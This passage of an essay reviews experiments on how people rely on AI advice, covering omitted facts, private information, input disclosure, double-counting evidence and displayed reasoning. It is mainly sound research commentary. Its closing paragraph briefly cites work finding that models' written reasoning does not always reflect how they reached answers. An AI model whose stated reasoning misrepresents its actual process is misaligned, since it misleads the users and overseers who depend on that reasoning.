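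This supports WYSIATI only indirectly. The researchers varied whether the text expressed uncertainty, but they did not test whether people allowed for missing information when told about it. Readers may be impressed by a long explanation because they have not thought about what it leaves out, or because they assume that a longer explanation reflects more knowledge, which is often a fair assumption when a person is explaining.

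Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians who could check the source reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

This result is evidence against the idea that people find omissions especially hard to detect. It may not apply to summaries of long hospital stays, where finding a missing fact takes much more reading than it does with a draft message. The result is also worrying because the physicians missed most of the mistakes of both kinds. It does not show why they missed them. Like the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the life-support simulation, some may not have checked, and others may have checked without taking in what they read.

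Doctors can also know about omissions and still like a summary. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians compared GPT-4o summaries of 30 discharge letters with the originals, item by item. Missing information was the most common error, yet nearly 70 percent of the overall ratings were "good" or "very good". The clinicians evidently thought the summaries useful despite the gaps. Their ratings are not a sign of WYSIATI, because they had the letters in front of them and had just looked for errors.

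These studies show that summaries omit relevant facts, that longer explanations raise confidence, and that physicians miss many omissions. Readers may miss them because the absent facts never come to mind, but this is an inference. None of these studies tested whether people search less after reading an AI answer, and participants judging the trivia answers were told not to look anything up.

### When stopping early is sensible

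A doctor who reads only the summary may be using her time well. Clinicians take more than five minutes on average to review a patient's record, according to an analysis that Kahl and colleagues cite. If the summary is usually good enough, those minutes may be better spent on the next patient.

This argument is sound as far as it goes. Checking the record is worthwhile if

p × d × H > c

where p is the probability that the summary lacks something important, d is the probability that checking would reveal it, H is the cost of missing it and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one summary in 50 lacks something important, a five-minute check would find it half the time, and we measure all costs in minutes of the doctor's time. Checking is then worthwhile only if missing the fact would cost more than 5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = 500 minutes. An unsafe discharge could easily cost that much, but most gaps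 in a routine summary would not.

Accepting the answer can also be the best option for people with no other source of knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave the same answer as the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

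But deciding when to stop requires a reasonable estimate of p, and the summary does not provide one. Experience may not help much either, because a doctor may never learn that a summary left something out. If she does not consider omissions at all, she in effect sets p to zero, and no check seems worthwhile however much is at stake. She may then stop at the same point as a doctor who has weighed the risk of a gap, for whom stopping early is efficient.

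The doctor could also read only part of the record. The GPT-4o summaries in Deschepper's study did worst on medicines, and medicines and allergies made up the largest group of failures in the audit of commercial products. With one minute to spare, she could compare the medicines and allergies in the summary with those in the record. She would still miss that the patient lives alone unless she had already thought to ask who would be at home.

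## Information the system never had, and the effect of disclosing its inputs

Suppose the doctor knows that the patient lives alone because the patient told her that morning. The discharge system does not use this fact, so it is the doctor's private information. She no longer has to look for it, but she has to decide how far to depart from the recommendation because of it.

### What a private fact is worth

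That depends partly on how much the fact changes the risk. Suppose 30 percent of patients who live alone return to the hospital within a month, compared with 10 percent of those who live with someone, and that one patient in five lives alone. A system that learned from past patients but has no data on living arrangements can only predict the average:

predicted risk = (0.2 × 30%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 14%

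If the hospital discharges anyone whose risk is below 25 percent, the system will recommend discharge. The doctor should raise the risk estimate to 30 percent and keep the patient in. If the patient lives with her daughter, the doctor should instead lower the estimate to 10 percent and discharge her as recommended.

The doctor could also correct too much. If she adds the whole 20-point difference between the two groups to the system's 14 percent, she gets 34 percent. That is too high because some of the past patients lived alone, so the 14 percent average already includes part of their extra risk.

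A fact missing from a system's inputs can still affect its predictions, and more so if other inputs are correlated with it. Suppose the inputs include the patient's age, and half of patients over 85 live alone, with the same risks as before. The system will then predict 20 percent for a patient over 85, and the right correction for one who lives alone is only 10 points.

A user should therefore depart from the system's advice more often, and further, when her private information matters more, and follow the advice when she knows nothing relevant that the system does not.

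Private information can also be worth much more combined with the advice than alone. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a very rare disease that doctors treat only if they are sure enough of the diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 has the disease and that doctors treat anyone who more likely than not has it. The doctor notices a sign at the bedside and the system finds an unrelated pattern in the laboratory results, each 40 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it.

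odds from either finding alone = 40 ÷ 999, a probability of about 4%

odds from both findings = (40 × 40) ÷ 999, a probability of about 62%

The two findings justify treatment only when combined, so a doctor who chose between her own view and the system's would leave the patient untreated.

### Giving the advice the same weight every time

People tend not to vary their reliance in this way, according to Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They propose that people take a weighted average of the algorithm's prediction and their own:

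final estimate = λ × algorithm's prediction + (1 − λ) × own estimate

The weight λ (lambda) is 1 for someone who copies the algorithm and 0 for someone who ignores it. A sound user would change λ from case to case. If people keep λ the same whether or not they have valuable private information, the researchers call this naive advice weighting.

Their experiments used predictions of demand for products, in which

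expected demand = 131 + 1.6 × public figure + 0.75 × private figure

The person and the algorithm both have the public figure, but only the person has the private figure, so the algorithm leaves out the last term. Suppose the private figure is the number of customers who have asked a shop's staff about the product. The table compares two products with the same public figure, 50, for someone who always gives the algorithm half the weight.

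| | 100 enquiries | 4 enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 211 | 211 |
| Person's own estimate | 270 | 230 |
| Final estimate (λ = 0.5) | 240.5 | 220.5 |
| Expected demand | 286 | 214 |

For the product with 100 enquiries, the algorithm's estimate is 75 units too low because it leaves out the enquiries. The person allows for them fairly well, and her estimate is only 16 units too low. Averaging the two estimates moves hers back toward the algorithm's and makes it 45.5 units too low.

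With 4 enquiries, the private figure adds only 3 units, so the algorithm is almost right. The person's own estimate is 16 units too high for some other reason, such as misjudging the effect of the public figure. Averaging now brings her mistake into the final estimate, which is 6.5 units too high, so she would have done better to copy the algorithm.

No single weight suits both products. With 4 enquiries, a λ of about 0.84 would give the right answer. With 100 enquiries, expected demand is higher than both estimates, so no average of them can reach it and the best λ is 0. The researchers describe a person with a constant λ as adhering too much to the algorithm when her private information is valuable and too little when it is not.

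Someone who cannot tell which of two estimates is better often does well to average them. If an algorithm is 20 units too high and a person is 20 units too low for unrelated reasons, the average is exactly right. But averaging works less well when a person knows why one of the estimates is wrong and in which direction.

In the first experiment, participants recruited online had access to the algorithm's predictions when they predicted demand for 20 products. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the expected bias toward naive weighting and calculated that it increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

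This finding supports WYSIATI only indirectly. The participants had the private information, and it could affect their own estimates, but they used it too little when deciding how much weight to give the algorithm. They may never have considered what the algorithm left out, or they may have considered it and found averaging easier than working out a separate correction for each product.

### Telling people what the system uses

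The second experiment tested whether telling participants which variables the algorithm used (feature transparency) would help them rely on it more selectively. They became better at judging when and how to depart from its predictions, and their prediction error fell by 25 percent.

This experiment tests input opacity more directly than the others described here, because the researchers changed what people knew about the algorithm's inputs without explaining its calculations. It shows that input opacity can make decisions worse, and that people can benefit from a list of inputs even when they do not know how the system combines them.

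It is less clear that the improvement came from correcting WYSIATI. Without the list, even a very careful person would have been at a disadvantage. Suppose she knows that each enquiry adds 0.75 units to demand, but thinks it equally likely that the algorithm has or has not counted the enquiries. Her best estimate for the product with 100 enquiries adds half of their effect:

211 + (0.5 × 0.75 × 100) = 248.5

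She is still 37.5 units too low, only slightly closer than someone who simply averages. More thought would not help her, because she doesn't know that the algorithm ignores enquiries. Once she knows this, she can add the full 75 units and get the right answer.

The list could have helped people by answering a question they already had about the algorithm's inputs, or by leading them to think about those inputs for the first time. Only people in the second group would have been showing WYSIATI. Enke's one-line hint distinguished between these possibilities better because it contained no new information.

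To find out, researchers could ask people who had not seen the list which variables they thought the algorithm used. If someone said she had been unsure throughout and had made smaller corrections for that reason, she would not have been judging as if what she saw was all there was. The question would have to come after the predictions, since asking it earlier could act as a reminder.

### Why a description of the training data did less

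Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried training-data transparency, telling people what data the algorithm had learned from. This made people adhere more closely to its predictions but did not significantly improve their performance.

The equations suggest why. Learning that an algorithm has studied a lot of relevant data is a reason to think it accurate in general, and so to give it more weight in every case. It does not tell people which cases the algorithm is likely to get wrong. Suppose that the description leads someone to raise λ from 0.5 to 0.7. Her final estimates become

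with 100 enquiries: (0.7 × 211) + (0.3 × 270) = 228.7

with 4 enquiries: (0.7 × 211) + (0.3 × 230) = 216.7

She relies more on the algorithm for both kinds of product, including where she has the best reason to override it. Her error falls from 6.5 units to 2.7 for the product with few enquiries, but rises from 45.5 to 57.3 for the product with many. Whether she does better overall depends on how many products of each kind she judges.

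A hospital that wants doctors to trust its discharge system might disclose that the system learned from two million hospital stays. The notice could make a doctor more willing to follow the system, but she still would not know whether any of those records included who lived alone. If the hospital measured only how often doctors agreed with the system, the notice would appear to have worked.

### Adjusting only for what the system lacks

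In the third experiment, the researchers tried to stop people from averaging at all. They encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information. In terms of the example, this replaces the weighted average with

final estimate = algorithm's prediction + estimated effect of the private information

The method works even if people judge that effect imperfectly. Suppose someone thinks each enquiry adds 0.6 units, when it actually adds 0.75. She would estimate 211 + 60 = 271 for the product with 100 enquiries, which is 15 units too low. For the product with 4 enquiries, she would estimate 211 + 2.4 = 213.4, which is only 0.6 units too low. Any mistake she would have made about the public figure no longer matters, because she leaves that part to the algorithm.

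Balakrishnan and colleagues report that this intervention reduced prediction error by 34 percent. They describe it as a further improvement on feature transparency, but the two percentages come from separate experiments, so the difference between them may not precisely measure what the instruction added.

The method assumes that the algorithm handles the shared information well. If someone typed the public figure as 500 instead of 50, the algorithm would predict 131 + 800 = 931. A person following the instruction strictly would add something for the enquiries and order nearly a thousand units. Someone who had made her own estimate would notice the prediction was absurd. A hospital that taught doctors to adjust only for private information would still need them to question a recommendation based on another patient's blood test.

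It also assumes that a correction can be added on. That was true of the demand equation, where an enquiry adds the same amount whatever the public figure is, but medical facts often interact. Living alone may matter little for a healthy patient of 30 and a great deal for a patient who has just started a drug that makes her dizzy. The doctor would then need to know both that the system ignores living arrangements and what else is true of the patient.

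### Lists of inputs and lists of omissions

The demand task had only two figures, so anyone who learned that the algorithm used one could immediately see that it lacked the other. A hospital system might use 300 variables, and its doctors would probably notice that one was missing only if they were already thinking of it.

A designer could shorten the list by showing only the facts that matter most for the patient. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses systems that show people a chosen subset of features. It finds that the best subset depends on whether people consider why the system chose those features. The optimal algorithms for people who do are more complex and may confuse people who don't. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a shortened list could lead to selection neglect, in which people ignore why those facts were chosen.

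Another option is to tell people what information the system lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tested this in an online experiment, reported in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. They gave participants prompts about "unobservables", which are features that may affect the outcome but are unavailable to the model, and examined how participants combined this information with the model's output.

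The prompts changed how people combined the two but did not necessarily improve their predictions. The effects also varied with how much people already knew about the subject.

These results are compatible with the benefit of feature transparency. A person can know that the system lacks a fact without knowing how large a correction to make. López-Pérez and colleagues found something similar when they told people that some balls were missing from a sample but not how the computer had selected them. People who know little about a subject may correct by the wrong amount, or correct for something that hardly matters. A prompt about unobservables will probably help most when people have a good idea of how much the missing fact matters.

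A reminder can make people think of missing evidence without improving their accuracy. Researchers studying WYSIATI who measured only accuracy would then wrongly conclude that people had not thought of it.

### Professionals with context that the system lacks

The demand experiments were deliberately simple. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied professional radiologists, who have years of practice in combining information. Each radiologist read cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information the AI lacked, such as the patient's clinical history.

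Contextual information that the AI lacked improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists could evidently make good use of this information, but they had more trouble combining it, and what they saw in the image, with the AI's prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as statistically independent of their own information. The researchers calculate that, because of these mistakes, a hospital would usually do best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. They add that this would change if the mistakes could be corrected.

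The experiment varied private information but not what the radiologists knew about the AI's inputs. It therefore did not test whether people forget that the AI lacks some information, and it bears only indirectly on WYSIATI.

An experiment with a simpler task had a more encouraging result. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) asked people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI had not used. These participants adjusted the AI's estimates well enough that people and AI together did better than either did alone.

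The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why one combination succeeded and the other did not. A likely reason is that a photograph is easy to separate from a table of facts about a house. Someone who sees a ruined kitchen can lower the AI's price without reconsidering the number of bedrooms. A radiologist and an AI examine the same X-ray, so much of what the radiologist knows is also available to the AI, and she has more trouble telling which part of her opinion is new.

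Private information also doesn't guarantee a good override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants on bail. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' decisions to override were no better than random. The remaining judges did better than the algorithm.

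The judges could see the defendant in court, so most presumably had information that the algorithm lacked, but many seem to have reacted to facts with little predictive value. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the more successful judges made greater use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events. Simply encouraging these judges to override more often would have helped few of them. The court would need to know which facts justify an override and how much each one raises or lowers the risk.

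People may also have little time to think about this. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly. A doctor with a full ward may know that a system ignores living arrangements but not stop to work out what that implies for each patient.

### When people give advice too little weight

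The radiologists' reluctance to use the AI's predictions shows that people don't always defer to machines. This is consistent with WYSIATI, because the recommendation is only part of what a radiologist sees. She also sees the image, and her own impression of it may seem more compelling than a number on the screen.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and a colleague, 2025) reports on an online fact-checking experiment that examined the reasons for this reluctance. Participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they underestimated the AI. Persuading people that the AI is accurate would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Participants also put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction, so the same people could investigate too little and still give the AI too little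 weight.

The fact-checking study also estimated that the best way to divide the work was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and pass uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work.

People also give too little weight to other people's information. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of people to learn about the contents of an urn by drawing balls from it. In an experiment with 292 adults, participants gave their partner's information 41 percent less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the balls come out.

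The experiment involved no machine, and the participants had little reason to distrust what they had seen for themselves. Their partner's evidence was also available to them, so their neglect of it cannot be a case of WYSIATI in the narrow sense. Some of the resistance to AI advice may have the same source as this neglect.

This makes studies of reliance harder to interpret. A doctor who ignores a system's advice may have private information that justifies doing so, or she may prefer her own evidence regardless. If she follows the advice, she may have given it proper weight, or she may have failed to consider what information the system lacked. Her agreement rate alone does not distinguish these cases. Researchers have to compare how she responds when her private information is valuable with how she responds when it is not, as the demand experiments did.

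### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information, a mistake called correlation neglect. People make this mistake when they count two opinions as separate evidence even though both rest partly on the same facts.

Suppose one patient in ten develops a complication, so the odds are 1 to 9. A blood test gives a result that is three times as common in patients who will develop the complication as in those who won't. The doctor multiplies the odds by three, which gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25 percent. The system also reports 25 percent.

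If the system used only the same blood test, its report adds nothing, and the doctor should stay at 25 percent. If it used a scan she has not seen, and the scan is independent evidence of the same strength, she should multiply the odds by three again, which brings them to 9 to 9, or 50 percent. The screen shows 25 percent in both cases, so she cannot choose the right response without knowing the system's inputs.

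Correlation neglect would lead her to say 50 percent in both cases.

Amin and colleagues have developed a mathematical account of when this mistake makes AI advice harmful. They define the value of information, v, as the amount by which it would reduce a person's expected loss if she used it as well as possible. If H is what the person knows and A is the AI's signal, the value that the AI adds to her knowledge is

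v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

In words, this is the value of both together minus the value of what she already knew. If the AI only repeats her information, it adds nothing, however accurate it is. The actual benefit is smaller than v(A | H) whenever she combines the two badly:

benefit of the advice = v(A | H) − penalty for using it badly

Advice makes her decisions worse if the penalty is larger than the value added. A perfectly rational person would never face this problem, since she could ignore advice that did not help.

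To see how the penalty arises, suppose a doctor wants to estimate a patient's true blood pressure and has ten independent readings, each with an error variance of 1. Variance measures how widely the errors spread, so lower is better. The average of her ten readings has a variance of 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1. A system then reports the average of the readings it has. The doctor knows how many readings it used and assumes they are all new to her.

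| Readings used by the system | Doctor alone | System alone | Doctor treats all as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 new ones | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| 2 of the doctor's ten | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| The doctor's ten and 10 new ones | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.056 |

If the system's two readings are new to the doctor, she is right to include them, and her estimate improves. If they come from her own ten, she counts them twice and gives them too much weight, so her estimate would have been better without the system. If the system has all ten of her readings and ten more, its figure improves her estimate, but accepting that figure unchanged would improve it more.

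The general model by Amin and colleagues produces a similar pattern, which depends on the overlap, or the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, even someone who ignores the overlap benefits from the advice. When it is intermediate, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps. When it is high, double-counting does so much harm that letting either the person or the AI decide alone is always better.

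In all three situations, the AI alone eventually does best as it becomes more capable, provided people do not learn to use its advice better. The model takes people's neglect as fixed, and it is a theory rather than a measurement of how doctors behave. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which might in some cases partly offset the harm from counting shared evidence twice, though a hospital could hardly rely on that.

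The model gives a further reason to disclose inputs. A list of variables could tell a doctor which of her facts the system lacks and which it has already counted. The demand experiments support using disclosure to identify what the system lacks, but they do not establish that it helps people avoid counting a fact twice. This is because the algorithm in the example based its whole prediction on a figure that the person also had, and the researchers measured the accuracy of her final estimate, not whether she had counted that figure twice.

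What a doctor learns about one system may not apply to another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) measured how human and AI forecasts were related across different topics. It divided their covariance by the variance of the AI's forecasts, which shows roughly how much the human forecast tends to rise when the AI's rises by one unit. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, this ratio sometimes changed considerably between topics, so methods for combining the forecasts that worked on one topic could do worse on another.

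The relationship can also change when developers improve a system. Amin and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make its users perform worse. Suppose the hospital gives its discharge system access to the nursing notes, and the system now predicts the correct risk of 30 percent for the patient who lives alone. If nobody tells the doctor, she may add the same 16 points as before and arrive at 46 percent.

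## Whether showing the system's reasoning helps

A doctor can learn from a list of inputs which facts a discharge system used, but not how the system got from those facts to its recommendation. The usual remedy is to show reasons. For example, the screen might list a normal white cell count, improving kidney function and two days without fever as reasons to discharge the patient.

Such reasons could make missing evidence easier to notice. They all concern the patient's body, so a doctor who reads them may realise that the system did not account for her home situation, and may then remember that she lives alone. Reasons may also reveal evidence that the system had, such as a slightly low sodium level, which a recommendation alone would not show.

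Kahneman's account suggests that showing reasons could also make people less likely to question a recommendation. A doctor who sees only "discharge" has to come up with reasons herself, and she may think of some against it. If the system also gives her reasons that fit together, she may feel that the question is settled and stop looking for reasons against it.

These predictions differ most clearly when the advice is wrong. If reasons expose gaps, people who see the reasons should reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. If reasons mainly make a story more convincing, people should accept more advice whether it is right or wrong. These effects are hard to distinguish in an experiment where the system is nearly always right, because accepting everything then looks like good judgment.

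### Hiring with a fact that the AI lacked

In the preprint *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave people a decisive fact that an AI did not have and varied how much of the AI's reasoning they saw. The 752 participants, recruited online, played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and later also for "personality fit", which stood for what an interviewer learns by meeting someone.

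The researchers generated the right answers with a formula. Each extra point of education added 1 to the log odds that the company hired the candidate, each point of experience added 1.2, and each point of personality fit added 1.5. One more point of fit therefore multiplied the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. For a candidate who would have an even chance with a fit of 3,

with a fit of 5: odds = e^(2 × 1.5) ≈ 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%

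with a fit of 1: odds ≈ 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%

Someone who knew the fit score often had good reason to overrule an AI that did not.

Participants had to work out the pattern from ten past hiring decisions, which the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had. For the first 20 candidates, both had only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw the fit scores, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked these. Uncertainty about whether the AI had this decisive information therefore can't explain the results that followed.

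For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct one. Some participants saw the recommendation with no reasoning, after a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Others also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third group saw an extensive version with three different arguments for the same recommendation.

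| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, without fit scores | Agreement with the AI, with fit scores | Accuracy gained with fit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Showing people the AI's reasoning made them agree with it more on both sets of candidates. For the first 20, the added agreement made people slightly more accurate, because the AI was better at the task than they were. For the next 20, people with the fit scores could do better than the AI, but those who had seen its reasoning still agreed with it more than those who hadn't.

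Once participants had the fit scores, agreement fell and accuracy rose in every group, so they were using what they knew. But agreement fell by 11.5 points in the group without reasoning, compared with 8.7 for brief reasoning and 9.0 for extensive reasoning. Accuracy also rose less in both groups that saw reasoning. These differences were statistically significant. The length of the reasoning hardly mattered, unlike in the trivia experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where longer explanations made people more confident.

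The effects were modest. Over 20 candidates, the rise from 77.3 to 81.7 percent amounts to less than one extra agreement per person. The smaller accuracy gains may overstate the harm. The researchers measured each group's gain from its own accuracy on the first 20 candidates, which reasoning had improved a little. A group that starts with higher accuracy gains less even if its final accuracy is the same.

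Chen and colleagues describe the agreement rate as trust, although it measures reliance. They conclude that reasoning leads people to trust the AI too much and "crowds out" their private information. WYSIATI could be the reason, if a tidy argument about education and experience pushed the fit score out of people's minds. But the reasoning may simply have made the AI more persuasive in general. One way to compare these explanations is to calculate how often people went against the AI:

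without fit scores: 11.3% with no reasoning, 9.3% with extensive reasoning, a fall of about 18%

with fit scores: 22.7% with no reasoning, 18.3% with extensive reasoning, a fall of about 19%

Extensive reasoning reduced disagreements with the AI by almost the same share whether or not people had a fit score that the AI lacked. If the reasoning had mainly made people forget the score, the reduction should have been larger when they had it. Brief reasoning reduced disagreements by about 12 percent without the score and 18 percent with it, which is more consistent with forgetting, though the effect on the first 20 candidates narrowly missed statistical significance. In the demand experiments, a description of the training data led people to give an algorithm more weight whether or not they knew something it lacked. Reasoning may have had a similar effect here.

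The experiment is direct evidence about process opacity but only indirect evidence about WYSIATI, because participants could see the fit score on their screens. The task was also simplified, with a formula for the right answer. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although about six in ten said they had some hiring experience. Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn from results that overruling the AI had become more worthwhile.

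Chen and colleagues are unsure how experts would respond. A doctor might be more confident in her own knowledge than these participants were, or she might find the reasoning more convincing because it used the language of her field.

### Seeing the formula behind a price

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see exactly how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

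The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and the researchers made sure participants knew how many. Everyone could see all eight features, and the predictions were the same whether or not the formula was visible, so the comparison mainly concerned process opacity.

Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for the single bedroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. A person who could see the $350,000 figure had enough information to spot the problem.

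In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who did not. A second experiment, with all prices divided by ten in case New York prices had confused people, produced the same result. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they evidently understood it, but they did not use that understanding to catch the mistake.

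The simple formula also did not help with ordinary apartments. People followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although they would have done better by copying either model's predictions than by adjusting them.

In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before hearing about the model. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that starting with the apartment gave people time to notice its odd layout, and that the numbers in the formula had distracted people in the earlier experiments.

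In a fourth experiment with 800 people, half saw a warning that the strange apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the system less than the others did, as before. People who saw the warning corrected it more overall, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

This closely resembles the effects of harder sums and a one-line hint in Enke's experiments. But in the apartment experiments, nothing was missing from the screen, since every participant could count the bedrooms and bathrooms. The apartment results support WYSIATI only indirectly, by showing that extra detail about a system can distract people from the case in front of them.

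In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it, which may also have influenced the results. Those who could not see the formula guessed too low for the strange apartment, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for its layout. These low guesses may have pulled down their own estimates of the price. The difference remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation.

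The low guesses show that people assumed an opaque model had accounted for something it left out. The assumption may have helped them in this case, but it would mislead a doctor using an opaque discharge system that left out the patient's living arrangements.

### Clearer explanations and greater trust

Showing an AI's reasons might have good and bad effects at the same time. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in an experiment where 200 people judged whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer, and how strongly. The original AI was right 98 percent of the time, so the researchers altered its input data until it was right only half the time.

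Over twelve cars, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good, as one might expect from an AI that was no more accurate than chance.

The researchers then asked participants how transparent the AI seemed, how competent they thought it was, and how far they considered it responsible for the outcome. People who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches than others with the same trust and the same view of its responsibility. But they also tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible, and people who did either made more harmful switches. In the researchers' statistical model,

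direct link from perceived transparency to harmful switches = −0.255

link through trust = 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211

link through responsibility = 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217

total = −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

The total effect is positive, so people who thought the AI was transparent were more likely overall to follow its wrong advice. This would reconcile the two predictions, because a clear explanation would help people examine advice but also make them less inclined to do so.

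The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the figures. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI transparent, and people who already trusted it may have been more likely to call it transparent. The explanations raised perceived transparency only slightly, by 0.192 in the same units. Multiplying that by the total of 0.173 gives an effect on harmful switches of about 0.03. The plain correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 200.

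Matschak and colleagues therefore offer a plausible account of why explanations have mixed effects, but they do not show that explanations increased overreliance in their experiment. They also did not withhold any evidence about the cars, so the study relates only indirectly to WYSIATI.

### Where reasons improved judgment

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge whether an AI had correctly answered difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of them could follow an argument about physics or chemistry but could not have solved the problem themselves, so they depended heavily on the explanation. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, so someone who accepted every answer would have been right only half the time.

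There were 25 people for each kind of display. One group saw only the answer. Others saw the full reasoning that the AI had generated before answering, a summary of that reasoning, or an argument for the answer written afterwards. (The remaining group saw arguments on both sides.)

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
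| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning is persuasive but uninformative, and that it makes people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures for the full reasoning do not support this. People who saw it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy rose from 53.8 to 60.4 percent. The results for the argument written afterwards fit the conclusion better, since it increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But each figure in the table comes from only about 100 judgments, so a four-point difference in how often people accepted wrong answers could easily be chance.

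The researchers also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted only 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. Confusing reasoning seems to have been a useful warning, because most of the answers that came with it were wrong.

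This would be expected if people stop questioning an answer when its explanation is coherent and keep questioning it when the explanation is not. However, the researchers did not vary coherence, so people may have disliked some of the reasoning because they had already noticed a mistake in it. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

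### What displayed reasoning leaves out

The reasons a system shows may not be the ones that produced its answer. In the hiring experiment, Chen and colleagues found the AI's original reasoning too long to show, so they had a language model shorten it. They told the model to give three reasons supporting the final decision in the extensive version, and to state a clear decision in the brief version without concluding that the case was difficult.

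In the one published example, a candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The reasoning in the brief version was that the company had once rejected someone with the same experience and 4 for education, so it should reject this candidate too. But among the ten past cases, the company had hired someone with 4 for education and only 2 for experience, and rejected someone with 4 for both. More experience seems to have counted against people, which makes little sense unless something else, such as personality fit or luck, affected the decisions.

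The brief version mentioned neither of these cases. The extensive version mentioned the person with less experience, but only to say that the new candidate did not fit that profile either. Setting the conflicting cases side by side might have made readers wonder what the AI was missing. Chen and colleagues thought reasoning might help people because it naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of doubt, but their rewriting probably removed many of these. The experiment is therefore better evidence about polished summaries than about an AI's original reasoning.

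According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning. The original reasoning text can also be incomplete. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, as evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

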